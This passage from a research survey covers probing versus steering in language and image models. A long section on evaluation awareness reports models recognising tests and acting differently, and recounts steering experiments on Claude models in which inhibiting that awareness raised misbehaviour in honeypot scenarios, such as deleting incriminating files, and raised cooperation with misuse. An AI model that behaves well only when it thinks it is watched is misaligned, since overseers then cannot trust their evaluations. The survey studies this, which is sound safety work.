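$N$ is the set of sentences, and $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the model's probabilities for the next token without and with the push. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero if the push changes nothing. They set the budget to the value of $K$ that a moderate push along the mean difference produced, which was between 0.0013 and 0.0028 depending on the model and concept. They steered along each direction at six strengths and interpolated to find its effect at this budget.

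The experiments covered two concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, the prompt was the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect was the change in the log-odds of positive words such as "great" against negative words such as "awful".

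The table shows which directions in the family worked best for probing and for steering, including every direction within one standard error of the top. The last two columns compare the effects of steering along the direction at $\lambda = \tau$, which is near the best probe, and along the mean difference.

| Concept and model | Best probing | Best steering | Effect at $\tau$ | Effect at $\tau$, matched texts |
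|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | $\tau$ to $3\tau$ | $316\tau$ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | $\tau$ | $100\tau$ to $316\tau$ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | $0.3\tau$ to $\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | $\tau$ | $10\tau$ to $32\tau$ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

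In every row, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference had an AUROC as low as 0.60 for truthfulness in Gemma, not far above chance, but steering along it still changed the model's answers.

Most of this can be explained by assuming that only the part of a push along $\Delta\mu$ affects behaviour. Directions at the probe end have a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with $\Delta\mu$, and the budget allows them a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as large, so they still push less far along $\Delta\mu$ than $\Delta\mu$ itself does. The shapes predicted from this assumption had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 with the six steering curves. The calculation underestimated the effect of some intermediate directions, especially for sentiment, so other parts of the push must sometimes matter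 too.

Sentiment seemed to be a partial exception when Sadeghi and Becker trained the probes on up to 120 words of each review but steered with a prompt containing only the first 24 words and the added phrase. The best probes steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two was 27% to 56% more effective. When Sadeghi and Becker used the steering prompt for both training and steering, the advantage of the intermediate direction disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The texts used to compute a direction can therefore matter as much as the formula.

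They also repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model, giving 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Steering worked better at the mean-difference end in 59 of them. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where steering with the mean difference had no effect. The count makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because the 60 combinations come from only three models and the effects on truthfulness were close to zero in the upper layers of Llama and Gemma. The general pattern still seems solid for these models, but it concerns only directions from the formula above, not trained probes.

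Probing and steering directions also transfer differently between models. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit linear maps between the activations of each pair of models. A probe kept 81% to 91% of its above-chance AUROC in the new model, while the mean-difference direction kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect. The mean difference did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of this gap is due to the AUROC scale, since a value near 1 changes little even when the classes move noticeably closer together. On a measure without that ceiling, the probe did better in nine of the 12.

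### Instructions from the system prompt and the user

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied 41 conflicts in which the system prompt and the user give a model opposite instructions. In one, the system prompt specifies plain English and the user asks for JSON. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts.

They predicted which side would win from the activation at the last token of the prompt. The mean difference had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes) of 0.81, a logistic probe 0.92 and the covariance-adjusted direction $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$ 0.97. A classifier given only the conflict, the wording of each side's instruction and what each side had asked for reached 0.80. Only the last two directions therefore did much better than a classifier using these features of the prompt.

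Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested steering on four conflicts, generating 768 answers per setting. Without steering, the model followed the system prompt in 13.2% of answers. Steering along the covariance-adjusted direction, which separated the outcomes best, raised this only to 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. Steering along the average of four logistic probes, each trained on one conflict, worked best, raising the rate to 53.0%.

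This result agrees with Sadeghi and Becker's. The direction that failed was the covariance-adjusted one, although the paper's name for it, "IID mass-mean", is easy to mistake for the plain mean difference. Balp-Straffon and colleagues added only $10^{-6}$ to the diagonal of $\Sigma_W$ before inverting it. Sadeghi and Becker put $\tau$ at about 0.01 in the same model, so if the scale was similar here, $\lambda$ was about $0.0001\tau$. That is closer to the probe end than any value Sadeghi and Becker tried, and they found truthfulness effects close to zero for $\lambda$ up to about $0.1\tau$.

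The agreement covers only one end of the family, because Balp-Straffon and colleagues never steered with the plain mean difference. Their best direction came from trained probes, which Sadeghi and Becker's results don't cover. At the same strength, the four probes individually achieved 11% to 26%, while the average of their directions achieved 39.5%. Each probe may contain parts specific to its own conflict, and averaging would shrink those parts while keeping what the four have in common. Even so, the best setting had almost no effect in two of the eight arrangements (four conflicts, each with the instructions either way round).

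### The angle between detecting and steering

The angle between the direction that detects a concept and the direction that changes behaviour might predict how hard the behaviour is to steer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* tests this idea on Gemma 2 2B and reports an angle of 0° for output format and 83° for hallucination, but these numbers are less informative than they look.

The format experiment concerns the markers that Gemma puts around JSON code. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final activation and that token's output weights. Subtracting the code marker's weights from the opening brace's weights gives a direction that distinguishes the two formats, and pushing activations along it removes the markers from every test answer. The angle between the detecting direction and the steering direction is 0° because they are the same vector. A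 direction computed from the activations was nearly perpendicular to it.

The hallucination test used questions about invented places, such as the capital of Norlandia. The detecting direction was the average output weights of cautious opening words minus the average for confident ones. The steering direction was calculated the same way, as the average for words that begin a refusal minus the average for words that begin an answer. The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83°, and it ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. The authors describe this small positive value as a robust signature of the gap between detection and control.

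It may instead reflect the choice of words, since the lists overlap. "I" is on the positive side of both contrasts and "The" on the negative side of both, while "It" is on opposite sides. If all the token vectors were equally long and perpendicular to one another, this overlap alone would give

$$\cos = \frac{\tfrac{1}{20} + \tfrac{1}{20} - \tfrac{1}{20}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{10}{25}\cdot\tfrac{8}{16}}} \approx 0.11$$

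Real token vectors aren't perpendicular, but the same lists could produce a similar value in any model.

The authors conclude that the angle doesn't predict how steerable a behaviour is. Many directions can detect the same thing, and their two detectors for invented places had a cosine of only 0.11. The detecting direction, turned 15° towards the refusal direction, raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions. But the authors did not try the unrotated direction on those questions, and on an earlier set of 20 questions the rotation added only one refusal.

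In their most useful result, the mean difference perfectly separated questions about invented things from questions about real ones, but steering along it made the model refuse less and invent more. The mean difference is therefore not always a good steering direction.

Sadeghi and Becker had more success with a related concept. They asked factual questions, computed the mean difference between questions that a model could and couldn't answer correctly, and pushed the models towards "unknown". The models then declined 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions they had been answering wrongly and inconsistently, but only 2 to 5 points more often on questions they had been answering wrongly and consistently. The labels may explain why this worked better than the attempt in Gemma 2 2B. The models already declined most of the "unknown" questions, so the mean difference was close to a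 contrast between declining and answering. The mean difference in Gemma 2 2B contrasted two kinds of question, regardless of how the model responded.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

A single direction can mix parts that a model uses with parts that it doesn't. Researchers can try to separate them with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that they train to rewrite each activation as a sum of vectors from a large dictionary:

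$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the fixed direction of one *feature*, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active for the current input. Training favours accurate sums in which most of the $f_i$ are zero, which researchers hope will make each feature correspond to one recognisable concept. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, for example, one feature was active for 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones. Amplifying it up to 50 times produced no extra refusals, so a single feature can also detect a concept without steering behaviour. *AxBench* expresses scepticism about steering with such features in general, and its subtitle includes the words "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders".

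Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used features to take a truth probe apart. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual statements incorrectly and recorded whether it gave "True" or "False" the higher score. Their probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Substituting the sum above into the probe's score gives

$$w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i)$$

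so they ranked the 16,384 features by the size of $w^\top d_i$, the weight the probe gives to each. They also ranked the features by how much a small change in $f_i$ would alter the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The two rankings had only 22 features in common among their top 200, although chance would give between two and three.

Tiwari and colleagues then removed features by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the activation. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing an equal number of features found only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The output was always a valid "True" or "False". On held-out statements the gap was smaller: removing shared features flipped 12.2% of the answers, and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

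Removing 16 shared features didn't make the model honest. It flipped 90 answers on a set of 800 statements, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues regard the consistent direction of the flips as a sign that the features are causal. But the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so about 80 of 90 random flips would also have gone from "True" to "False".

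The study shows that the features with the largest probe weights are a poor guide to what the model uses, but it doesn't show that the probe itself is a poor guide. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers. Removing another set of 16 features flipped 17.6%. These were chosen by how much each feature contributes to the probe's score, taking its activity into account, and the selection did not use the model's sensitivity. These results come from one layer of one model, with one sparse autoencoder.

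### Concepts that a model encodes but does not express

In the cases so far, at least one push changed the model's behaviour, but in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) describe a case where pushing did no better than chance. They gave language models engineering sketches as plain text, listing the type and coordinates of each line or circle, and asked how two of the shapes were related, with eight possible answers such as "parallel", "tangent" or no constraint.

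Linear probes on eight models scored 0.68 to 0.73 on macro-F1. This measure weights all eight possible answers equally, and guessing scores about 0.125. The models' own answers scored only 0.03 to 0.34. Mistral 7B, for instance, chose "coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for such preferences helped, but even the best model reached only 0.38.

Liang and colleagues then shifted activations in three of the models along the mean difference from "no constraint" to "parallel". At most 7.0% of the answers changed to "parallel", compared with up to 8.2% for random directions of the same length. They had more success restoring original activations after corrupting the input, but they scored that experiment on the probe's predictions, so it doesn't show an effect on the model's answers.

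Weak steering is probably not the reason, at least for Llama 3.1 8B. The longest vector added had a length of 8, and Sadeghi and Becker report that a whole activation at layer 14 of the instruction-tuned version has a length of about 10. The direction may have been unsuitable. The probe read the activations of the two shapes separately, whereas Liang and colleagues averaged them before computing the mean difference and then added the same vector to the activations of both shapes. Being parallel is a relation between two lines, so changing the activations for both in the same way may not create it.

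The models may also not have used the relation to choose their answers. Training on only 400 labelled pairs raised their scores to between 0.64 and 0.70, but this doesn't show whether that was the reason, because training can change the representation as well as its connection to the output. When a push doesn't change the answer, the result is therefore hard to interpret unless some other intervention on the same model does change it.

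### Controls for a steering claim

A successful push is easier to interpret, provided that the researcher has ruled out some duller explanations.

When steering changes a model's behaviour, one possible explanation is that a random push would have worked too. When Sadeghi and Becker steered towards "unknown", a random direction with the same side effect also made the models decline more often, by 7, 9 and 1 percentage points on the uncertain errors, compared with 44, 30 and 18 for the mean difference. Without that comparison, the effect in Qwen would look almost 50% larger than it is. A single random direction may be unrepresentative, so it is better to try many. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* tested 100 random directions for output format, along with ten directions built from irrelevant pairs of tokens, and none of them removed the code markers.

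The random control also has to disturb the model. Most features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given input, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. When Tiwari and colleagues removed random features, the model's output probabilities barely changed. The 1% flip rate from this control is therefore a weak baseline, and the probe-only features are a more useful comparison.

Pushes of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, so a budget like the one Sadeghi and Becker used is valuable. The budget has limits, because a push may affect neutral sentences only a little and the actual task prompts much more. This happened when they replaced addition with a rotation that acts only on some activations. In Llama and Qwen, the rotation was two to ten times as active on the task texts as on the neutral ones for directions near the probe end and in the middle of the family.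 The mean difference had no such increase, so the comparison was no longer fair. Measuring side effects on unrelated questions in the same format would be a stricter test. The same concern applies to steering a model's awareness that it is being tested, because a push that damages its answers in general could look like a change in that awareness.

Finally, researchers have to read the steered output, because automatic scores can be misleading. In one setting, Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered with a single logistic probe trained on all the conflicts together, and compliance with the system prompt appeared to double to 27.6%. But 98.3% of the answers were repetition loops that the automatic checker had scored as real text. The paper's main results therefore count only genuine answers. In this setting, that would leave at most 13 of the 768 answers, so a compliance rate would mean little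 unless the number of genuine answers was reported with it.

An automatic checker can also misjudge fluent text. In one example from the same study, the system prompt specified the present tense and the user asked for the past. The steered model replied in the future tense ("You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money"). The checker counted this as obedience to the system prompt because it tested only for past-tense verbs and found none. The test that Tiwari and colleagues used is weaker still. It checks whether the output is a valid "True" or "False", so a model that answered "False" to everything would pass.

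## Whether a model registers that it is being tested

Safety researchers judge language models largely by how they behave in tests, assuming the models behave much the same way in ordinary use. The assumption fails if a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use, an ability called *evaluation awareness*, and acts differently in each. Fortune (2025) reports that safety researchers received this message from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5: "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

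Such remarks can make a test nearly useless. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model often remarked that it was being tested. The tests used extreme scenarios, such as an opportunity for blackmail. In a passage of the system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) quoted by Simon Willison, Anthropic explains that it did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in real situations of that kind.

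A model's activations might also distinguish tests from ordinary use even when its output doesn't mention this. And a model might mention a test without behaving differently because of it.

### A direction from 16 pairs of prompts

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They computed a mean-difference direction from only 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work. In each pair, one prompt suggests ordinary use ("You are talking to a real user:") and the other suggests a test ("You are talking to an AI evaluator:"). They took the activation at each prompt's last token and subtracted the mean for the test prompts from the mean for the ordinary-use prompts, so prompts that resemble ordinary use should score higher along the direction.

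Heidari and colleagues tested the direction on 100 real user messages from WildChat and 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say something false. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in all six models. Random directions averaged about 0.5, but they would do so even if each one separated the prompts well, because reversing a direction turns 0.7 into 0.3. The paper also reports that the random directions' scores stayed close to 0.5, which is a more useful control because it shows that individual random directions separated the prompts poorly.

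Next they measured how often the models mentioned a test. Each model answered 1,000 MASK prompts three times, and another language model, GPT-5.4, rated the outputs from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model changes its answer because it believes it is being tested). For every model, at least 93.9% of outputs scored 0.

A second, looser rating from 0 to 100 was above zero for 57% to 67% of outputs from two of the six models, the instruction-trained Olmo models. But this rating mostly reflected reasoning about an assigned role, such as a spokesperson's duty to protect a client. Heidari and colleagues read 80 outputs that had scored 0 on the strict scale and at least 75 on the loose one, and only four explicitly mentioned evaluation, so the strict scale seems more accurate.

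The direction's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in absolute value at every layer of every model. Yet steering towards "test" had a clear effect in three of the four models steered. The average rating rose by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B, from starting values below 0.1. In Qwen3-32B, the effects were irregular and steering sometimes produced empty answers.

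In public checkpoints of the Olmo models, the direction already separated the two kinds of prompt before instruction training, and it separated them better after the first stage of that training. Steering became more effective at every later stage only in the smaller Olmo model, though the paper's abstract does not limit the claim to that model. In the larger one, steering had its strongest effect before any instruction training.

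### How a weak correlation and a causal effect can both hold

A correlation measures whether natural differences between prompts go along with differences in the output. Steering can push an activation much further than those differences do. In Qwen3-8B, the longest push was 0.8 times the length of an average activation.

Suppose a model mentions a test whenever $e + n > 8.4$, where $e$ is its internal signal for "test" and $n$ is everything else that affects the decision, such as the topic. Across a set of prompts, $e$ and $n$ are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 5. The model mentions a test in about 5% of its answers, and the rank correlation between $e$ and these mentions is only about 0.09. Adding 10 to $e$ raises the rate to about 62%. The signal is a cause of the mentions in both cases, but its natural variation is too small to have much effect on them.

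The rarity of mentions also limits the correlation. If a share $p$ of outputs mention a test and $A$ is the AUROC with which a score picks them out, the rank correlation is approximately

$$\rho = (2A-1)\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

If every non-zero rating counts as a mention, $p$ is 6.1% for Olmo3-32B, so even a perfect score could reach a correlation of only 0.41. The limit is 0.07 for Nemotron, the model with the fewest mentions. The highest correlation in the study, 0.188 in Qwen3-32B, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74 (or 0.26 if the relationship runs the wrong way), which makes the relationship look much less negligible than the correlation does.

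The same limit applies to random directions, however, and in four of the six models their best correlation was at least as high as the probe's, reaching 0.134 in Qwen3-32B. So there is little evidence that the probe's direction predicts mentions, even allowing for their rarity. The comparison also used only prompts from MASK, which are all tests, and a direction could separate tests from chats without ranking one test above another.

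Steering might instead work through a pathway that the models don't normally use. The "test" prompts contain words like "AI evaluator", and steering strongly towards those prompts could simply make a model talk about evaluators. Heidari and colleagues describe random-direction baselines for classification and correlation but none for steering, so we also don't know how much equally strong steering in a random direction would have raised the ratings.

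### Separating tests from the format of tests

Benchmark questions differ from user chats in topic, style and length, and a probe could track any of these. Heidari and colleagues consider this unlikely because the 16 pairs they used to build their direction match in style. However, this matching does not control for differences among the prompts they tested it on. MASK prompts, for instance, often assign the model a role, and a direction built from matched pairs can still respond to that difference.

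Nemotron's results suggest that something like this happened. When Heidari and colleagues averaged the score over all tokens of a prompt, the AUROC in the middle and late layers was about 0.3, so MASK prompts scored as more like ordinary use than real chats did. Thresholds set on two other benchmarks, covering school mathematics and common misconceptions, gave below-chance accuracy on MASK. A direction that represented being tested shouldn't change sign from one benchmark to another.

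Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, separated format from context. They first asked 37 models whether conversations came from an evaluation. The best model had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human annotators in earlier work. They then used 5,733 prompts from a dataset by Viliana Devbunova that crosses two formats (benchmark and casual) with two contexts (evaluation and deployment). A prompt in benchmark format could therefore belong to either context. Many models that had done well on the conversations fell to around chance:

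| Model | AUROC on conversations | AUROC with format and context crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 0.676 | 0.508 |
| Qwen3 8B, non-thinking | 0.675 | 0.459 |
| Qwen3 4B, non-thinking | 0.667 | 0.541 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.644 | 0.491 |

The Gemma and Llama models in the table were right on more than 90% of evaluation prompts in benchmark format but almost none of the deployment prompts in that format, so they were evidently relying on format. The best score on the crossed data was 0.622, from a Gemma model with only 1 billion parameters.

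Probes on the same crossed data did somewhat better. In ten Gemma models, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.75. But the average over all layers was only 0.46 to 0.60, and the best layer could be anywhere from the second to the last. Some of the apparent success may therefore come from picking the highest of 25 or more values. Choosing the layer on separate data would have settled this. According to Nayan and colleagues' summary, Devbunova found that ordinary probes mainly tracked format, but that probes trained on data separating format from context recovered a real signal for context.

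Nayan and colleagues used a logistic probe to separate test-like from deployment-like questions in Gemma 2 9B Instruct. The probe's AUROC was 0.996 and stayed above 0.98 after they altered the prompts, while the model's own accuracy at the task fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%. They infer that the changes damaged the model's answers but not its internal representation, which they call format-invariant.

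The changes were too uniform to show that, because each of the three added the same text to every prompt. Any difference in style between the two kinds of question therefore remained for the probe to use. Two of the three additions also stated that the model was being tested. With the simpler of these, the model's accuracy rose by 27.5 points on test-like questions and fell by 57 points on deployment-like ones. A model that believed the statement would behave this way, so the fall in accuracy is not a clear failure to recognise context.

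### Steering at several layers

Nayan and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at layers 4, 9 and 15 at once and again asked it whether conversations came from an evaluation. Without steering, its AUROC was 0.676.

| Push | Learned direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Towards "evaluation" | 0.552 | 0.685 |
| The opposite way | 0.601 | 0.608 |

They state that random vectors reproduced none of the effects, but in the second row the random vector lowered the AUROC almost as much as the learned one. The model's answers are better evidence. Steering along the learned direction raised the share of deployment conversations that the model labelled as evaluations from 67% to 83%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 46%. Nayan and colleagues found that steering a single layer had hardly any effect, but they used different models, so the number of layers may not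 explain the difference.

These results concern the model's statements about a conversation. To measure a change in behaviour, Nayan and colleagues gave the steered model 200 harmful requests. Steering towards "evaluation" raised its compliance rate by 7.5 percentage points, or 15 requests, while steering with the random vector lowered it by 2.5 points.

Safety researchers usually worry about the opposite, a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. This result also conflicts with another in the paper. Across 35 models, telling the model that a grader would assess its response lowered average compliance with harmful requests from 18.0% to 13.2%, and telling it the situation was real lowered compliance to 12.2%. Perhaps the direction partly represents hypothetical situations. When Nayan and colleagues framed tasks as hypothetical for one model based on Llama 8B, outright refusals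 fell from 16.5% to 10.7%.

Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), found that steering test awareness could affect compliance with harmful requests. Hua and colleagues, in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (2026), trained a model to write Python type hints (notes on what kind of data the code handles) during evaluations. Steering then made it behave during an evaluation as it would in deployment. They had computed the steering vector before this training, so it could not simply have captured the new habit. But they had deliberately trained the model to link the habit to evaluations, and a model that learned such a link another way might respond differently to steering.

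### Inhibiting awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes similar experiments on a model before its release. Researchers chose 14 vectors that might represent evaluation awareness and steered against each one. Ten were features from sparse autoencoders, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one about an AI undergoing testing and one about an AI having a conversation.

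The main test used 100 "honeypots", scenarios that give the model a chance to misbehave, such as by deleting incriminating files when nothing records the deletion. The table also includes two other tests and, for comparison, the older Claude Sonnet 4.

| Test | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misbehaves, unsteered | Misbehaves, steered | Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
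| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

In the honeypots, all 14 vectors reduced mentions of testing, but most either raised misbehaviour to only 1–5% or didn't raise it at all. Steering against ten random features reduced mentions less and produced no misbehaviour. This is good evidence that disruption alone doesn't explain the result. However, the random features matched the other features in length but not the four vectors from prompt pairs, whose lengths varied.

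The 8–9% is the highest result from 14 vectors, at a strength that Anthropic tuned for the largest visible effect without seriously degrading the output, so it could overstate the model's true rate of misbehaviour outside tests. It could also understate that rate if the vectors left much of the awareness in place.

In the financial-crimes test, some steering vectors made the model mention testing less often, but it still never misbehaved. In one honeypot, by contrast, the unsteered model refused to delete files and didn't mention a test, while the steered model deleted them. Anthropic takes this as suggestive evidence that awareness of being tested can affect behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it. But the steered model did no reasoning about the deletion, which is unusual when it misbehaves without steering, so Anthropic notes that steering may simply have impaired its reasoning.

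Anthropic also ran longer tests on 50 scenarios, in which another AI model set up a situation and responded to Sonnet 4.5's actions. The strongest vectors increased concerning behaviour well beyond the range for random features. Most of it was passive compliance with harmful instructions rather than pursuit of the model's own harmful goals. Across the steering conditions, the less the model mentioned testing, the more concerning behaviour it tended to show. Anthropic notes that one internal representation might affect both, or that mentioning a test might itself discourage misbehaviour. Deleting such remarks from a transcript and letting the unsteered model continue would help separate these explanations.

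Natural variation in the features was again a weak predictor of behaviour. Anthropic sampled ten answers per honeypot from an earlier version of the model and checked whether four of the features predicted what it did. Among answers that did not mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Unlike the Mila experiment, this one measured what the model did and found some link between the features and behaviour, though Anthropic stresses that the features explain only a small part of the variation.

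Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness. It adds that this doesn't require strategic deception, because recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. Anthropic also can't rule out that some vectors mix awareness with good behaviour. The label "Fake or suspicious content" raises a related problem, because a model that becomes less suspicious in general may cooperate with a dishonest request whether or not it would have recognised a test.

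### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated these experiments in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, inhibiting the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects on other tests. Mowshowitz adds that steering reduced the awareness the model expressed much more than the awareness it did not express. If so, a steered model may still treat a situation as a test even when it no longer says so.

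METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply.

The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers the model's unexpressed awareness of being tested and attempts to inhibit that awareness. According to hugobowne's summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, a measure based on the model's internals detected awareness in about 29% of the test scenarios. Steering against it increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. The steered model still misbehaved less than the unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

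By June 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 was mentioning testing significantly more often than earlier models had. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that its internal representations also seem to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

Anthropic raises another possible explanation for the increase in misuse with Opus 4.6. The model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, and it might do this with real requests too. Steering would then make the model look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. Mowshowitz remarks that this should not be hard to test. One way would be to inhibit the same directions on real misuse attempts from ordinary traffic. If the unsteered model refuses these requests and the steered model cooperates, the directions also help the model refuse real misuse.

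## Depth and physics in image and video generators

Researchers who edit an image generator's activations can check the result without a probe, although not all of them do. They can look at where the objects are in the finished picture or measure the picture with separate software. By contrast, it is hard to check from outside whether a language model detects that it is being tested.

In the early demonstration *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen and colleagues studied whether version 1 of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, represents the geometry of a scene internally and uses it. The model's pictures usually look like coherent three-dimensional scenes, even though its training data included no explicit depth information.

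### Probes for depth and for the main object

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 images, using 15 denoising steps for each. The generated scenes have no known true depth, so they labelled the images with two existing programs. TRACER marks the pixels of the most eye-catching object, and MiDaS estimates the relative distance of every pixel. After discarding corrupted or explicit images, flat artwork, and pictures in which TRACER found no object, they had 246 images to train the probes and 371 to test them.

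They trained a separate linear probe for every self-attention layer and every step. Each probe uses the same weights at every location, so it can't simply memorise where objects usually stand. For the main object, they measured the overlap between the predicted region $A$ and TRACER's region $B$ with the Dice coefficient,

$$D = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

which is 1 for identical regions and 0 for separate ones.

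| Activations | Step | Overlap, main object | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Same network with random weights | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| VAE | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| VAE | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The VAE (variational autoencoder) is a separate network that converts images between pixels and the compressed form that Stable Diffusion works with. The random network's figures are its best results, while the trained network's are averages over several layers, so the comparison, if anything, favors the random network.

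The random network controls for what the architecture passes along without learning, but not for properties that correlate with depth. In photographs, distant things tend to be smaller, blurrier and higher in the frame, and a probe could score well by reading a mixture of these properties.

### Depth before the picture is visible

At step 5, when the decoded image still looked mostly like noise to a human viewer, the probes were almost as accurate as at the end. In one example, the probe outlined the main object at step 2. In another, it recovered the layout of a hotel room by step 5, whereas MiDaS, applied to the partly denoised images, failed until step 11. Since the labels come from the finished image, an early probe predicts where things will be in that image.

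The comparison with TRACER and MiDaS favors the probes, because each probe was trained on activations from its own step, noise included, while the two programs are designed for clean pictures. A detector trained on the noisy images might also have found the object, so TRACER's failure doesn't show that the noisy image lacks the information. Still, the probes can predict much of the layout from activations in the first third of the process.

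### Moving an object by editing activations

To test whether the model uses this information, Chen and colleagues tried to move the main object without changing the prompt or the starting noise. The method is the one that flipped discs in Othello-GPT, with a map of the picture in place of a board:

1. Take the region that the object occupies in the original image and shift it by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. (The images are 512 pixels wide.)
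2. Start generating the same image again, and pause when a chosen layer has computed its activation.
3. Adjust the activation along the gradient of the probe's error until the probe reads the object in its new place.
4. Put the edited activation back and resume. Do the same at the self-attention layers in the second half of the network during the first five steps, then let the model finish by itself.
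5. Run TRACER on the new image and compare its region with the shifted one.

The depth intervention shifted the whole depth map and edited every self-attention layer during the first three steps. Five random shifts per test image gave 1,855 edits of each kind.

The median overlap with the shifted region was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original image, which is well above zero because a large object still overlaps with its own shifted outline. The median depth error against the shifted map was 0.63, compared with 1.02. These effects are convincing, particularly because TRACER and MiDaS measured finished pictures rather than activations. They also supplied the probes' training labels, so they might share some errors with the probes, but their measurements could not have changed unless the picture did.

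Both comparisons use the unedited image as the baseline, rather than an equally large edit in another direction. They show that the picture moved towards the target, but not how much of the movement was specific to the probe's direction. A random edit probably wouldn't have matched these results, because nothing would steer the object to the chosen place. A stricter control would be an edit guided by a probe for another property that varies across the picture, such as colour. Shifting a whole depth map also shifts every outline in it, so a model that represented only outlines could respond in much the same way.

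In another experiment, Chen and colleagues tested depth more directly by copying an object to a second place in the depth map and then moving the copy progressively further away. A second object appeared in the image, and it became blurrier with distance and in one case smaller. The change in size is weak evidence, because they had already shrunk the copy in the target map to respect perspective. The blur is more interesting, because the target map did not specify any. But they made these maps by hand and report only a few examples.

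### When a concept can still be changed

Late edits couldn't effectively move the object, and extending edits beyond the first five steps added almost nothing. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Görgün, Sammani and colleagues (2025) switched the prompt partway through generation to measure how late many different concepts could still be added. The model might begin with "a realistic photo of a person" and continue from a chosen step with "a realistic photo of an old person". A separate vision-language model then checks whether the person in the finished image looks old. The share of random starts that pass this check is the *concept insertion success* at that step.

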